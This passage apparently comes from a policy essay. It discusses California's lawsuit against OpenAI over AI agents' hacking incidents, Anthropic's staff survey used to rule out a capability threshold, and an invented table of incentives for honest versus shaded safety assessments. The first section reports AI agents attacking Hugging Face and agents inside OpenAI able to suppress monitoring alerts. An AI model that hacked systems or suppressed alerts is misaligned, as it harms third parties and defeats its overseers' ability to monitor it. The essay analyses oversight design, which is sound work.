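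California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents, and that the company's safety promises were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI says that it has been transparent about the attack and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

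According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), part of Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and of withholding the full list of incidents. If a court agrees, companies will have a stronger reason to answer investigators fully.

But Bonta also used information that OpenAI had volunteered. He cited its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report's finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could conclude from this that publishing less is safer. California could reduce that risk by being lenient towards those who report their own mistakes, as American aviation is.

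The case also concerns events that left records. It would be much harder to prove that a company misjudged what its model might help a terrorist do, especially if its assessors sincerely believed what they wrote.

### One doubtful finding under three arrangements

Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 is a good case for comparing these remedies. Five of the 16 answers were initially yes, but none were after a follow-up, and Anthropic used the survey to rule out AI R&D-4 for the model.

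Without a threshold that required an answer, Anthropic might never have surveyed its staff. But there was no outside reviewer, and the same people who needed a "no" wrote the questions, decided whom to contact again and summarised the replies. A prosecutor could have challenged the summary as misleading under SB 53, which was already in force. Anthropic could have replied that it had published the original answers two pages later and had followed up in good faith.

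A reviewer whose findings didn't trigger any required action would do roughly what METR did when it criticised the survey. The public record would improve and the next survey would probably be better, but the company could still release the model. METR published its criticism in May, three months after the launch.

With both, the outcome depends on when the reviewer gets involved and what the company must do if the reviewer is unconvinced. Suppose METR had seen the survey before release, and Anthropic had been required to treat the threshold as crossed unless METR found the rule-out convincing. Anthropic would then have had to write an affirmative case about misaligned goals. It had already chosen to write a similar report, so it would have had little reason to resist. If Anthropic had been required to pause for a year whenever METR was unconvinced, it would have had strong reasons to look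 for a more lenient reviewer, limit METR's access or argue about the scope of the review. METR would also have felt some of the pressure that Karnofsky described, since answering "we can't tell" could have forced a company to stop.

The earlier arithmetic can be extended to show this. A reviewer can expose a weak argument even if the model turns out to be below the threshold, so shading now carries a second possible loss, M, for being caught defending a true conclusion badly. The expected cost of shading becomes p × (q × L + (1 − q) × M). In this invented example, q is 0.2, L is 400, M is 100 and R, the commercial harm from an alarming finding, is 10:

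| Arrangement | Chance of exposure (p) | Trigger cost (T) | Cost of shading | Cost of candour | What pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe trigger, no reviewer | 0.1 | 90 | 16 | 100 | Shading |
| Reviewer, no trigger | 0.5 | 0 | 80 | 10 | Candour |
| Severe trigger and reviewer | 0.5 | 90 | 80 | 100 | Shading |
| Severe trigger, reviewer with fuller access | 0.8 | 90 | 128 | 100 | Candour |
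| Milder trigger and reviewer | 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 50 | Candour |

A reviewer can most easily make candour worthwhile when there is no trigger, but then the finding doesn't oblige anyone to act. Adding a severe trigger restores the incentive to shade the assessment unless the reviewer is very likely to detect the shading. A company can lower that chance by restricting interviews or reserving the right to approve publication. If Anthropic attached a severe consequence to its weapons threshold today and kept SecureBio on its current terms, its assessors would be closer to the first row than to the fourth.
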